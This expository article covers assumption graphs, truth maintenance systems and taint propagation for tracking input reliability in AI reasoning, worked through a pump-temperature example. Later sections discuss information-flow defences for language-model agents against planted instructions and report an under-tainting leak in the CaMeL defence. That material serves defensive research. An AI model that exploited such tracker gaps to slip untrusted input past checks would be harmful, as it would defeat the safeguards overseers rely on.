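# Assumption graphs and taint propagation for tracking the reliability of inputs to AI reasoning

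## What is tracked, and the words for it

Assumption graphs and taint propagation both track what a conclusion depends on. An assumption graph records the premises behind each step of an inference, so that a person or program can trace a conclusion back to its inputs. Taint propagation gives each input a trust label, which records how far its source deserves trust, and passes that label on to whatever a program or model derives from the input. Assumption graphs came from artificial intelligence research in the 1970s and 1980s, and taint propagation came from computer security. Both matter again because language models now read web pages, call tools, and save notes that they later reason from.

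Before answering a hard question, a language model often writes out intermediate working, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each reasoning step in it starts from some claims, called premises, and draws a further claim from them. Some premises are conclusions of earlier steps. Others, called assumptions, come from outside, such as a sentence in a document or a sensor reading, and the reasoner accepts them without deriving them from anything else in the record. Even a certified laboratory report is an assumption if the reasoning takes it as given.

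*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines premises more strictly, for written mathematics. The premises $P_i$ of a step $s_i$ are a set of earlier steps that meets two conditions. First, a checker who sees only $P_i$ can verify the step, written $F(s_i \mid P_i) = 1$. Second, removing any one step from the set makes the check fail, so $F(s_i \mid P_i \setminus \{s_j\}) = 0$ for every $s_j$ in $P_i$. Linking each step to its premises turns a linear text into a directed graph, with steps as nodes and premise links as edges. The graph has no cycles because a step's premises always come before it.

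### The pump example

Suppose an operator at an industrial site asks an assistant whether a pump may run at 60 °C. The assistant has four sources: A, a manufacturer's data sheet; B, a site maintenance log; C, an anonymous forum post; and D, a laboratory report. It concludes K, "the pump may run at 60 °C", through two intermediate claims: S1, "the seal is of type X", and S2, "type X tolerates 60 °C". Five steps are available.

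| Step | Premises, all of them needed | Claim derived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | S1, the seal is of type X |
| 2 | B and D | S1, the seal is of type X |
| 3 | C | S2, type X tolerates 60 °C |
| 4 | D | S2, type X tolerates 60 °C |
| 5 | S1 and S2 | K, the pump may run at 60 °C |

Step 1 needs two sources because neither the data sheet nor the log is enough to establish S1 alone. The data sheet might list the seal fitted to each pump model, while the log records which model is on the site. Steps 3 and 4 each need only one source, since the forum post and the laboratory report both state the temperature tolerance directly.

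The graph has the assumptions A, B, C and D at the bottom, with no arrows coming in. S1 and S2 are in the middle, and K is at the top. Plain arrows from premises to claims don't show which premises are needed together. Three arrows into S1, from A, B and D, look the same whether S1 needs all three sources, any one of them, or, as here, the log (B) plus either A or D. One remedy is to draw each step as its own node. Arrows from A and B meet at node 1, arrows from B and D meet at node 2, and an arrow runs from each node to S1. *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) draws its dependency graphs this way, with separate nodes for assumptions, other claims and rules.

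Current formats for recording model reasoning differ widely in how much of this grouping they keep. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) draws a separate edge from every premise to the derived claim, so the edges don't show which premises belong together. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), one edge can start from a set of steps, which preserves "A and B together", but each step has only one such set, so the format cannot record alternatives. Mukherjee and colleagues' definition has a similar problem. The sets {A, B} and {B, D} both satisfy it for S1, but their union does not, because either A or D could then be removed without harm. The pump example requires a record of both joint premises and alternatives. *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (2026) specifies such a record, in which every stored claim has a set of alternative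 justifications and each justification is a set of premises.

*AutoResearch* (2026), a framework for automating research, keeps the identifier of a missing premise in its joint group, on the grounds that dropping it would silently weaken the claim. If someone deleted the maintenance log and the software then removed B from step 1, S1 would appear to follow from the data sheet alone.

Step 5 also assumes that the seal is the part that limits the pump's temperature. The example treats this as true, but none of the four sources states it. Such premises are common in real reasoning, and a graph leaves them out unless somebody adds them. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025) proposes that people who articulate an assumption should separate it from the claim it supports and say whether either is implicit. *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) similarly has the model list the premises a task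 requires before solving it and label each one as given, inferred or missing, but this helps only with premises the model lists.

### How one bad input spreads

If the laboratory mixed up its samples, D is wrong. Steps 2 and 4 use D, so an assistant that relied on them would carry the mistake into S1, S2 and then K, even if the steps themselves are valid. Mukherjee and colleagues use "accumulation error" for a step that is valid in isolation but has at least one incorrect premise, and "native error" for a mistake in the step itself, such as a miscalculation. A reviewer who checks only whether each step follows from its premises will catch native errors but miss accumulation errors.

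The number of claims at risk can grow quickly. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) had a language model build a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, from 300 cancer research abstracts, including 61 that journals had since retracted. The model extracted 2,785 assertions. Applying published rules for combining biomedical relations then produced 21,373 further links, nearly eight per assertion. None of those links directly quotes a source, so searching for a retracted abstract's text would not find the links that depend on it.

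How much a bad input spoils depends on whether the conclusions drawn from it have other support. *GitSwarm* (2026) sets a task in which every derived note has exactly one true parent, so one retracted note in the middle of the archive invalidates every conclusion below it. In the pump example, step 4 still delivers S2 even if C turns out to be worthless. Deleting everything downstream of a bad source therefore also removes any claims that have other support, while deleting only the source leaves everything derived from it in place.

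Bad inputs of this kind are not rare. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched peS2o, a corpus of scientific papers, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, and estimated that it contained about 12,229 of them, roughly one in three. In 79% of a checked sample of 145, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. The paper also drew 400 retracted papers at random and found that later publications had cited 212 of them a year or more after the retraction. Some of those citations may be criticisms, and an attempt to establish how the citing papers used the retracted ones failed its own quality control. The citations therefore show that retracted papers continue to circulate, but not necessarily that later work relies on them. Language models also do not reliably withdraw work that depended on a cancelled premise on their own. *NAQD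 Env* (2026) tested three models on 350 scenarios, and they withdrew at most 6% of the work they should have withdrawn.

### Origin, support and truth

Where a claim came from, what supports it, and whether it is true are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Suppose the assistant copied S2 from the forum post (C) without opening the laboratory report (D). The claim's origin is C, but D also supports it, even though the assistant never read it. Whether type X really tolerates 60 °C depends on the rubber and would be the same if none of the four documents existed.

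*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of records kept by agents (language models that act through tools), has the fullest treatment of the difference between origin and support. It defines one text as *deriving* from another when it was produced by transforming the other, for instance by copying, summarising or translating. A text *supports* a claim when taking the text as given raises the warrant for the claim above a threshold that the annotators fixed in advance. Either relation can hold without the other. A botched summary derives from its source even though the source doesn't support it, and a passage that supports a claim does so even if no agent has retrieved it.

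Origin also includes influence without any transfer of content. For example, a web page may lead an agent to send an email that contains none of the page's words. Wang and colleagues treat such influence as a causal relation, and they point out that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. To establish this influence, an investigator generally has to remove or alter the item and run the agent again, because a log shows only what the agent received. To check support, a person or another model reads the two texts side by side.

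| Question about a claim | What would settle it | Method that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: which inputs produced or influenced it? | Logs of what the model received; reruns with an input removed | Taint propagation |
| Support: which premises are enough to derive it? | Reading the claim against its premises | Assumption graph |
| Truth: is it so? | Evidence about the world, such as a test of the seal | Neither, on its own |

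The methods match their questions less closely in practice than in the table. A program can read origins off an assumption graph if the recorded premises are the ones the model used, but people often don't check this. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the match between the recorded premises and those that determined the output. Wang and colleagues say that because the model produces its own reasoning trace, a dependency read from the trace is the model's report, not an observation of the computation behind the answer.

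Support and origin also behave differently over a long chain. Derivation in Wang and colleagues' sense is transitive, so a summary of a summary still derives from the original document. Support in their sense isn't transitive, because one text can raise the warrant for a second above the threshold, and the second can do the same for a third, without the first doing so for the third. An assumption graph avoids this problem by requiring that the premises of each step together be enough to derive its conclusion. Drawing a merely plausible step as a derivation overstates how strongly its premises support the conclusion.

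A claim can be true or false whatever its source or derivation. A careful derivation from trusted documents can reach a false conclusion because the maintenance log names the wrong pump, and an anonymous post can be right. The record is also incomplete. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (Li and Song, 2026) describes the graph available to a system as an incomplete state of the evidence, not a complete account of truth. Choudhary adds that a language model may still produce a claim after its source is gone, because the model supplies the missing evidence from its training, even though the remaining sources do not support the claim.

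### Other names for the same work

"Assumption graph" and "chain taint" are descriptive names, not established terms. *Basic Elements of Logical Graphs* (2022) defines an assumption graph differently, as a part of a larger graph in which every node keeps all the assumptions it has in the larger graph. "Chain taint" here means taint that a claim inherits through earlier derived claims rather than directly from a source. The pump's K cites no document, so any taint in it must come through S1 or S2. The most similar-sounding term in print is "taintchain", which *Tendrils of Crime* (2019) uses for a system that traces stolen bitcoins from one transaction to the next.

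The relevant literature goes under four other headings. The oldest in work on reasoning is truth maintenance. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) describes a truth maintenance system as one that records the justifications for each belief and automatically retracts a belief when someone withdraws the assumptions it rests on. The computer scientist Jon Doyle developed the idea in the 1970s. The name has misled people ever since, because such a program keeps reasons and has no access to truth. Doyle renamed it "reason maintenance" in 1980, and Doyle (1983) called this "a less deceptive name". By contrast, the theory of belief change that became standard after 1985, known as AGM after the initials of its three creators, has no internal means of marking which beliefs are derived, according to Almeida and Casals.

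The corresponding word in database research is provenance, where a change to one stored row affects exactly the results that depend on it. *PACMI* (2026), a system for invalidating outdated memories in agents, cites both traditions as its origins. A third and much newer body of work, including that of Mukherjee and colleagues, builds reasoning chains whose steps are linked to their premises. The fourth is information-flow control, the security field to which taint propagation belongs. Its terms are sources, where untrusted data enters, and sinks, where data can do harm. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) applies these terms to language-model agents and warns that the older techniques do not transfer directly, because a model may reword untrusted text or only let it influence the choice of the next action.

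These fields rarely use the same term for the same object. Wang and colleagues note that a retrieved passage is called "evidence" in work on attribution, "context" in work on retrieval and a "taint source" in security. The forum post about the pump seal could be called any of the three.

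## Assumption graphs and what their logic guarantees

The pump example needs a record that shows which premises work jointly and which derivations are alternatives. Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 stores the steps that lead to each claim and works out which claims a program may currently hold. Johan de Kleer's system of 1986 also stores every minimal set of assumptions sufficient to derive each claim. Both systems apply fixed logical rules to the record, so one can state exactly what they guarantee and under what conditions.

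### Doyle's system

Both systems divide a reasoning program into two parts. The problem solver holds the knowledge of the subject, draws the inferences and reports each one to the truth maintenance system, which only records the inference and updates the status of the claims. As de Kleer (1986) explains in *An Assumption-based TMS*, the truth maintenance system treats every claim as a symbol without internal structure. For example, the problem solver may derive "a is Q" from "a is P" and the rule "every P is Q", but the truth maintenance system records only three symbols and a link between them.

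In Doyle's system, each claim has a node, and each step that yields the claim is a justification. A justification has two lists of claims. It works when every claim on the first list is "in", meaning currently believed, and every claim on the second is "out", meaning not currently believed. A node is in when at least one of its justifications works. It is out when the record contains no working justification for the claim. An out claim is not necessarily false, since a claim and its negation can both be out.

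The second list allows conclusions by default. *A Beginner's Guide to Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Mason, 1992) gives the example of a bird called Opus. The program concludes that Opus flies because he is a bird and "Opus does not fly" is out. From this it concludes that he will survive a push into the Grand Canyon. When somebody adds that Opus is a penguin, "Opus does not fly" comes in, so "Opus flies" goes out, and so does the conclusion that he will survive. Doyle used the word "assumption" only for claims that depend on something being out, so a claim could become an assumption or stop being one as the reasoning went on. Below, the word keeps its earlier meaning of an input from outside.

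Default steps, unlike ordinary steps, can also form loops that no assignment of in and out satisfies. For example, suppose X is in exactly when Y is out, Y is in exactly when Z is out, and Z is in exactly when X is out. Mason warns that Doyle's updating procedure never terminates on such a loop.

To withdraw an assumption, the program marks it out and follows the arrows forward, marking further claims out. Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, adds an exception: the program stops at any claim that has another justification. When the forum post is marked out, S2 and K stay in because step 4 still justifies S2 from the laboratory report. Doyle's system also requires that a claim's support not lead back to the claim itself. Otherwise, if S2 also had a justification from a note that relied on S2, the two could keep each other in after both sources were marked out.

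The program can also use these records to find the source of a contradiction. Shapiro imagines a program that has accepted a hundred claims one after another and finds that the next one contradicts them. With chronological backtracking, the program gives up the hundredth claim, then the ninety-ninth, and so on until the contradiction disappears, even if the third claim is at fault. With dependency-directed backtracking, it traces the contradiction through its justifications to the assumptions behind it and gives up one of them. It also stores the contradictory combination of assumptions, called a nogood, so that it never tries that combination again.

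De Kleer counts the calculations this saves on a small artificial problem. Three variables, x, y and z, can each be 0 or 1. Each feeds a calculation as laborious as the factorial of 100,000, and the result for y must differ from the results for x and z. Trying all eight combinations takes 24 calculations, and chronological backtracking takes 14. Eight of those 14 repeat factorials that the program discarded when it backtracked, so a program that keeps its records needs only six. It can also use the records to skip trying values of z once x and y are both 0, because no value of z can help.

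The main limitation of Doyle's system for tracing reliability is that it marks every node in or out for only one selection of assumptions at a time. To find out what would follow without the forum post, the program must mark the post out, update everything downstream, read off the result and then restore the earlier state. It must repeat this process for each selection it compares.

### De Kleer's support labels

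De Kleer's system avoids the relabelling by storing the answer for every selection at once. Let $J$ be the steps recorded so far and $E$ a set of assumptions. A claim $n$ holds in $E$ if the recorded steps derive it from those assumptions, written

$$E, J \vdash n.$$

Any $E$ that meets this condition is a support set for $n$. All four sources together form a support set for K, but not a very informative one, since some may be unnecessary. The program therefore keeps only the minimal support sets, from which no assumption can be removed without breaking the derivation. These sets make up the claim's support label. De Kleer calls a set of assumptions an "environment" and the list of minimal sets a "label".

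An assumption starts with a label that contains just itself, so the label of A is {A}. For a derived claim, the program computes the label from the labels of its premises:

1. For each step that yields the claim, pick one support set from the label of each premise and take their union. Do this for every possible combination of picks.
2. Pool the unions from all the alternative steps.
3. Delete every set that contains another set in the pool.
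4. Delete every set that contains a nogood.

In symbols, if step $k$ has premises $p_{k1}, \dots, p_{km}$ and $L(p)$ is the label of $p$, the pool after the first two operations is

$$\bigcup_k \{\, E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_m \;:\; E_i \in L(p_{ki}) \,\}.$$

The program takes unions within a step because the step needs all its premises (a logical "and"), and it pools sets across steps because any one step is enough (a logical "or"). If the claim's label changes, the program repeats the procedure for every claim that uses this one as a premise. The process must end because a finite number of assumptions can form only a finite number of sets. The order in which the problem solver reports its steps does not affect the final labels.

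A claim that holds under any assumptions has a label containing the empty set, because it needs none of them. This looks similar to an empty label, which contains no sets and means that the claim has no support. Two claims that justify only each other also have empty labels, because neither ever receives a first support set to pass to the other. For example, two maintenance notes that cite only each other would support no conclusion.

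De Kleer requires four properties of every label. Each prevents a different mistake, as the pump example shows.

| Property | Requirement | Mistake if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | The recorded steps derive the claim from every set in the label | K's label lists {A, C}, which cannot yield S1 |
| Consistency | No set in the label leads to a contradiction | K's label keeps {B, D} after B and D prove incompatible |
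| Completeness | Every consistent set that yields the claim contains some set in the label | K's label omits {B, D}, so K seems to fall with C |
| Minimality | No set in the label contains another | K's label lists {A, B, D} beside {B, D}, as if A mattered there |

Given these properties, a claim holds in a consistent selection of assumptions exactly when the selection contains every assumption in at least one of the sets in the claim's label. Answering a what-if question therefore requires only a subset test. De Kleer's program speeds up this test by storing each set as a row of bits, one per assumption. With the four sources in alphabetical order, {B, D} is stored as 0101, and the program can check whether a selection includes both B and D in a single machine operation.

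### The labels in the pump example

Steps 1 and 2 give S1 the label {A, B}, {B, D}, and steps 3 and 4 give S2 the label {C}, {D}. Step 5 requires both claims, and each has two support sets, so combining them gives four unions for K.

| Set taken from S1 | Set taken from S2 | Union | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | {C} | {A, B, C} | kept |
| {A, B} | {D} | {A, B, D} | deleted, contains {B, D} |
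| {B, D} | {C} | {B, C, D} | deleted, contains {B, D} |
| {B, D} | {D} | {B, D} | kept |

K's label therefore consists of two sets, {A, B, C} and {B, D}. If the forum post turns out to be worthless, K still follows from the maintenance log and the laboratory report. If the laboratory report turns out to be worthless instead, K still follows from the data sheet, the log and the forum post.

Both sets in the label contain B, so K loses its support if the log is wrong, however good the other sources are. A reviewer with time to check only one source should therefore check the log. As Shapiro notes, removing a derived claim means giving up at least one assumption from each of its support sets. The minimal ways to remove K are to withdraw B alone, A and D together, or C and D together.

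### Contradictory sources and the choice between them

Now suppose the laboratory report describes a seal removed from the pump on a day when, according to the log, the pump ran without interruption. The problem solver reports that B and D together lead to a contradiction, so {B, D} becomes a nogood and the program deletes it from every label. S1 keeps only {A, B}, S2 keeps both {C} and {D}, and K keeps only {A, B, C}. The union {A, B, D}, deleted earlier as redundant, does not return, because it also contains the contradictory pair. K now depends on C, the anonymous forum post, and would lose its only support if C were withdrawn.

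S2 is unaffected because neither of its support sets contains both B and D. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a reasoner that applied classical logic without restriction to all four sources could derive both K and its negation. Support labels limit the effect of the contradiction to claims that need the incompatible assumptions together. De Kleer counts this as one of the main advantages of his system, because a program can keep drawing conclusions from B and from D separately.

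A nogood shows that B and D cannot both be right, if the steps to the contradiction are valid. It does not show which one is wrong, and whether K holds depends on that. The largest consistent selections of the four sources are {A, B, C}, which leaves out the laboratory report, and {A, C, D}, which leaves out the log. K holds in the first selection but not in the second.

Shapiro calls the assumptions behind a contradiction its "possible culprits". Truth maintenance systems find them reliably but give little help in choosing which to give up. Mason describes the choice in Doyle's system as arbitrary, and a later system, SNeBR, just lists the culprits for the user. The AGM theory of belief revision, by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, addresses this choice by setting out conditions that any rational change of belief should meet, but it doesn't specify a mechanism.

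In that theory, a person's beliefs form a set $T$ that contains all its own logical consequences. Almeida and Casals describe three operations on it. Expansion, $T + p$, adds $p$ and everything that then follows. Contraction, $T - p$, removes enough that $p$ no longer follows. Revision, $T * p$, adds $p$ while keeping the result consistent. The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision from the other two:

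$$T * p = (T - \neg p) + p.$$

One first gives up whatever implies that $p$ is false, and then adds $p$.

Two principles guide what to give up: lose as little as possible, and lose the less important beliefs first. In the pump example they can conflict. Without the laboratory report, S1, S2 and K can all still be derived from A, B and C. Without the log, S1 and K are both lost. The first principle therefore favours dropping the laboratory report and keeping K, based on the forum post. But if laboratory reports rank above handwritten logs, the second principle favours dropping the log, and K is lost. Neither principle involves checking whether the seal was in the pump that day.

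Another condition of the theory, called recovery, fits badly with records of support. It requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores every original belief: $T \subseteq (T - p) + p$. Suppose an engineer stops believing S2 and therefore gives up both C and D, since either would imply it. A new test then confirms S2. Under recovery, the contents of the forum post and the laboratory report also return, because the contracted set still contains statements such as "if S2, then D". But the new test provides no evidence that the laboratory kept its samples apart. With support labels, S2 returns with the new test as its support set, while C and D stay withdrawn.

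Belief revision theory also requires more computation. A set that contains all its own consequences is infinite, so later work replaced it with finite collections of explicit beliefs. Almeida and Casals report that even then the operations are co-NP-complete in the worst case, so no known algorithm is fast on all inputs. In 1998, Shapiro knew of no truth maintenance system that automatically gave up the culprit whose removal eliminated the fewest other claims.

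### Withdrawing a step

Errors can occur in steps as well as in sources. Suppose a reviewer accepts all four sources but rejects step 2, which derives the seal type from the log and the laboratory report. S1's label is then just {A, B}, and {B, D} no longer yields K. {A, B, D} still does, because the data sheet and log give S1 and the laboratory report gives S2. But the program deleted {A, B, D} earlier because it contained {B, D}. If the program now deletes {B, D} without restoring {A, B, D}, K's label is incomplete, and K will wrongly appear to lose its support if C is rejected.

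Withdrawing an assumption therefore requires only a subset test, while withdrawing a step requires recomputing labels from that point on. If the step helped produce a contradiction, the program must also restore sets that it deleted as contradictory, potentially in every label. De Kleer calls direct removal "a bad idea" for that reason.

His remedy is to give each step that may need to be withdrawn its own extra assumption. Let R stand for "step 2 is valid". The label of S1 becomes {A, B}, {B, D, R}, and the label of K becomes {A, B, C}, {A, B, D}, {B, D, R}. Rejecting the step now means withdrawing R, and K's other two sets are already in its label. This matters when the steps are doubtful, as they are when a language model writes them. However, the remedy adds an assumption for every doubtful step, and labels grow quickly with the number of assumptions.

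### How large labels become

No set of assumptions in a label may contain another set in that label. With ten assumptions, there are 1,024 possible sets, and a label can hold at most 252 of them. It reaches that limit when it consists of every set of exactly five assumptions. For $n$ assumptions, Sperner's theorem gives the limit as $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$, which is 184,756 for twenty assumptions.

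Even an ordinary argument can produce large labels. Suppose a conclusion needs ten intermediate claims, and each claim follows from either of two separate sources. The whole argument can be recorded in twenty-one steps, but the conclusion has 1,024 minimal support sets, one for each way of picking a source for every claim. McAllester (1990) points out in *Truth Maintenance* that such exponential growth is easy to produce even in a graph without cycles. By contrast, working out what follows from one given selection of assumptions takes time proportional to the size of the record.

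De Kleer was more optimistic and thought his system was practical with a thousand assumptions. In the problems he had in mind, contradictions among a few assumptions rule out most larger sets, and he argued that cases where the program must consider every possible set are hard to construct. But McAllester's point still holds. The 1,024 support sets in the example above are only about a thousandth of the possible sets over twenty assumptions, but their number doubles with each additional intermediate claim.

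Whether the labels are worth computing depends on the questions to be answered. McAllester sees an advantage where labels stay small and a program runs queries on many different selections, or where someone wants the minimal sets themselves, as in diagnosing faults in a machine. Mason's group had the opposite experience with a program to interpret signals, in which chains were no longer than about ten steps and claims rarely had more than one justification. The first version resembled de Kleer's system and "ran like a snail". It spent most of its running time on dependency records, and its performance became satisfactory only after the group simplified them.

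Many systems therefore cap their labels, and the type of cap determines which guarantees still hold. One option is to keep every support set up to a certain size. With a limit of two assumptions, K's label is just {B, D}. That set is genuine and minimal, but if the laboratory report is withdrawn, K seems to have no support, although A, B and C still yield it. Another option is to keep a fixed number of sets per claim. If the program keeps only {A, B} for S1 and {D} for S2, it computes {A, B, D} for K, which then seems to depend on the data sheet even though it does not need it. In both cases the label stays sound, because every set it lists does support the claim according to the record. But the label may no longer be complete, so a missing support set is not evidence that none exists.

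### What the guarantee covers

Soundness gives a conditional statement about each support set. For {B, D}, the statement is that if the log and the laboratory report are correct, and steps 2, 4 and 5 are valid, then the pump may run at 60 °C. The truth maintenance system guarantees that the conclusion follows from these conditions, but it cannot test whether the conditions hold. Shapiro notes that no system of this kind can guarantee that anything it contains is true.

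The system also cannot check whether the steps are valid, so it relies on whatever supplies them. It treats claims as symbols without interpreting them, and therefore records a careless inference in the same way as a proof. In the 1980s, most steps came from rules that people had written and could inspect beforehand. When another program extracts the steps from a language model's text, an inference may be invalid, and the list of premises attached to it may be wrong.

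The last condition is that the record is complete. De Kleer states that his labels are correct relative to the steps recorded so far, and any new step may change them. Omissions can make K look stronger or weaker than it is.

| Missing from the record | What happens to K |
|---|---|
| A premise: the seal is the part that limits the pump's temperature | K seems to follow from B and D alone, although it also needs this |
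| An alternative step: step 4, from the laboratory report to S2 | K seems to fall with the forum post, although the laboratory report supports S2 |
| A contradiction: B and D cannot both be right | K seems to survive the loss of the forum post on two incompatible sources |

Contradictions are especially easy to leave out because the system does not detect them on its own. According to *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems*, a set of Temple University lecture notes, a basic system treats a sentence and its negation as two unrelated nodes. It acts on the conflict only after someone records a step from the pair to a contradiction.

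A reasoning system can miss claims that follow from its facts and rules, even when its record of them is complete. Suppose the log records only that the seal is of type X or type Y, and that both types tolerate 60 °C. It follows that the seal tolerates 60 °C, but no single rule gives this conclusion, because neither type is established. McAllester shows that the usual method, which applies one rule at a time to what is already known, misses conclusions of this form. De Kleer's original system avoids the gap by accepting only steps that lead from a list of claims to one definite claim, so it cannot express "X or Y" at all. McAllester judges that no efficient algorithm can be expected for finding every such conclusion.

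## Taint labels and what their propagation rules guarantee

Support labels treat all assumptions alike. K's label contains {A, B, C} and {B, D}, but it does not show that C is an anonymous forum post. Taint analysis adds that information. An analyst marks the sources of untrusted data and the sinks where it could do harm, and a program works out which data in between is tainted. In the pump example, the tool that fetches the forum post is a source, and a command that starts the pump would be a sink. A policy then specifies which labels each sink accepts. For instance, under a policy in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), an agent can make a consequential tool call only if the call and all its arguments are trusted.

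### The lattice of labels

The rules for combining labels come from work on military secrecy. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), the computer scientist Dorothy Denning wanted to stop information in a secret file from reaching a less secret one through a series of harmless-looking steps. Her model has a finite set of classes, a relation that defines which classes information may flow between and in which direction, and an operator that determines a result's class from the classes of its inputs. If the classes run from unclassified to top secret, the result takes the most secret class among its inputs.

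The same model works for trust. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, credit Biba with the observation that integrity mirrors confidentiality. Confidentiality keeps information from reaching the wrong destinations, and integrity keeps out information from the wrong sources. With the two labels T (trusted) and U (untrusted), trusted data may flow into untrusted places but not the other way round. The combined label, called the join and written $\sqcup$, is therefore

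$$T \sqcup T = T, \qquad T \sqcup U = U, \qquad U \sqcup U = U.$$

A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. More generally, a result computed from two inputs gets the join of their labels, which is their least upper bound: both labels may flow into it, and it may flow into any other label that accepts both. Denning explains why both conditions are needed. If a program may not copy $a$ into $c$, it must not assign $a + b$ to $c$ either, because the sum equals $a$ when $b = 0$. But if $c$ may receive $a$ and $b$ separately, it may also receive a value computed from them, so a stricter label would serve no purpose.

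Flow must also be transitive. If a program may copy $a$ into $b$ and $b$ into $c$, a rule against copying $a$ into $c$ directly would achieve nothing. Transitivity makes chain taint easy to compute, since a program that applies the join at every step labels the whole chain correctly without looking back at the original sources.

Labels can hold more than two values. Costa and colleagues describe a scheme in which a label is the set of people who could have written to a piece of data, and the join is the union of the sets. If the labels in the pump example were source names, a K derived from A, B and C would carry {A, B, C}. This label resembles a support set, but because it is a single list, it doesn't record that B and D would also have been enough to derive K. *APPA* (2026), a system for controlling what agents do with data, labels data with a set of permitted readers and a trust level.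 Combining two pieces of data keeps only the readers they have in common and the lower trust level. Taking the lower level is equivalent to taking the join above, because APPA puts trusted data at the top of its scale while the lattice puts it at the bottom.

### Explicit and implicit flow

Information can pass from one variable to another in two ways. In an explicit flow, the program copies the content or computes something from it:

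```
post   := read(forum)
limit  := post.max_temperature
answer := "The seal tolerates " + limit
```

In an implicit flow, the content decides which branch the program takes:

```
post   := read(forum);  answer := "yes"
if post.max_temperature < 60
then answer := "no"
```

No part of the post ends up in `answer`, since the programmer wrote both words in advance. But the post still determines which word the reader sees, even when the last line never runs. If the post gives 80 °C, that temperature is why `answer` stays "yes".

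A tracker that taints a variable only when an assignment runs will miss such cases. Denning demonstrates this with a program by J. S. Fenton, in which `a` is the untrusted input:

```
b := false;  c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

Suppose the tracker taints a variable whenever the program assigns to it under a tainted condition.

| | `a` is true | `a` is false |
|---|---|---|
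| Second line | skipped, so `c` stays false and trusted | runs, so `c` becomes true and tainted |
| Third line | runs on a trusted condition, so `b` becomes true and trusted | skipped, so `b` stays false and trusted |

At the end, `b` always equals `a`, but the tracker always labels `b` trusted. This error, called under-tainting, still occurs in practice. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports the same leak in CaMeL, a defence for agents in which a language model writes code and an interpreter tracks labels through it. CaMeL raised a variable's label only on the branch the program took.

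Denning proposed a repair in which the compiler finds every variable that a branch could change and updates its label whether or not the branch runs. A cruder repair treats everything after a tainted condition as tainted for the rest of the run. This is safe, but labels rise until most results carry the worst one. Sabelfeld and Myers call this "label creep" and consider it the reason purely run-time labelling has been too restrictive for general use.

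No tracker can avoid both over-tainting and under-tainting on all programs. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) illustrates this with the statement "if $f(x)$ halts then $y := 0$". Always being able to tell whether information flows from $x$ to $y$ would mean being able to tell whether an arbitrary computation halts, which is impossible. The paper's method therefore over-taints so that it never under-taints, by checking every flow the program text specifies, even if no run could carry it out. Given "if $x = 0$ then if $x \neq 0$ then $y := z$", it records a flow from $z$ to $y$, although the two conditions can never hold together.

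### Noninterference

A correct tracker should guarantee that untrusted data has not influenced anything labelled trusted. This property is called noninterference. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, one part of a system does not interfere with another if none of the first part's actions can influence what the second sees afterwards. Purdue University's lecture slides, *Noninterference*, present the 1982 paper on the subject by J. A. Goguen and J. Meseguer.

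For trust labels, let $t$ be the trusted inputs of a program, $u$ the untrusted inputs, and $P_T(t, u)$ the part of the output that the program labels trusted. Noninterference requires

$$P_T(t, u) = P_T(t, u') \quad \text{for all } t, u, u'.$$

In words, changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the trusted outputs. In the pump example, somebody could replace the forum post with any other text, and every output labelled trusted would stay the same as long as the other three sources did. A language model usually picks its words at random from a probability distribution, so two runs can differ by chance. The condition then becomes that every trusted output $y$ is equally likely in both cases:

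$$\Pr[P_T(t, u) = y] = \Pr[P_T(t, u') = y].$$

The formula compares pairs of runs, so the log of a single run is not enough to prove it. Swapping the forum post for another and getting the same answer is evidence about those two posts only. The general claim needs a proof about the propagation rules. Garby and colleagues give a machine-checked proof for a small programming language in which programs can prompt a model and run code that the model writes. As is common for such theorems, theirs still allows untrusted data to affect whether a run finishes.

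Such proofs hold even if the model misbehaves. APPA assumes that the model may propose any tool call, whether because of a planted instruction or its own bad reasoning. The guarantee depends on the ordinary software that attaches and checks the labels.

### Influence and truth

Noninterference says nothing about whether an output is correct. A program that prints "the pump may run at 60 °C" whatever it reads satisfies the formula perfectly, because no input influences it. The label on a claim and its truth can combine in all four ways:

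| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Untainted** | K follows from the log and the laboratory report, and the laboratory tested the right seal | K follows from the same two sources, but the laboratory mixed up its samples |
| **Tainted** | S2 comes from the forum post, whose author had tested such a seal | S2 comes from the forum post, whose author was guessing |

Within each row, the tracker receives the same inputs and assigns the same labels. A trust label records someone's prior judgement about a source, and propagation passes that judgement on without testing it.

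Errors can also arise without bad input. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that a computer system can damage the integrity of its data by computing incorrectly, even with no outside interaction. Strong integrity therefore requires proving the program correct, which is much harder than tracking flows. No such proof is available for language models, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes even when all their data is trusted.

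Untrusted sources are often right. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a web search for the population of New York City returns a trusted result of approximately 8.4 million as of 2021 and an untrusted result of around 8 million. An answer based on the untrusted result would be tainted but roughly correct.

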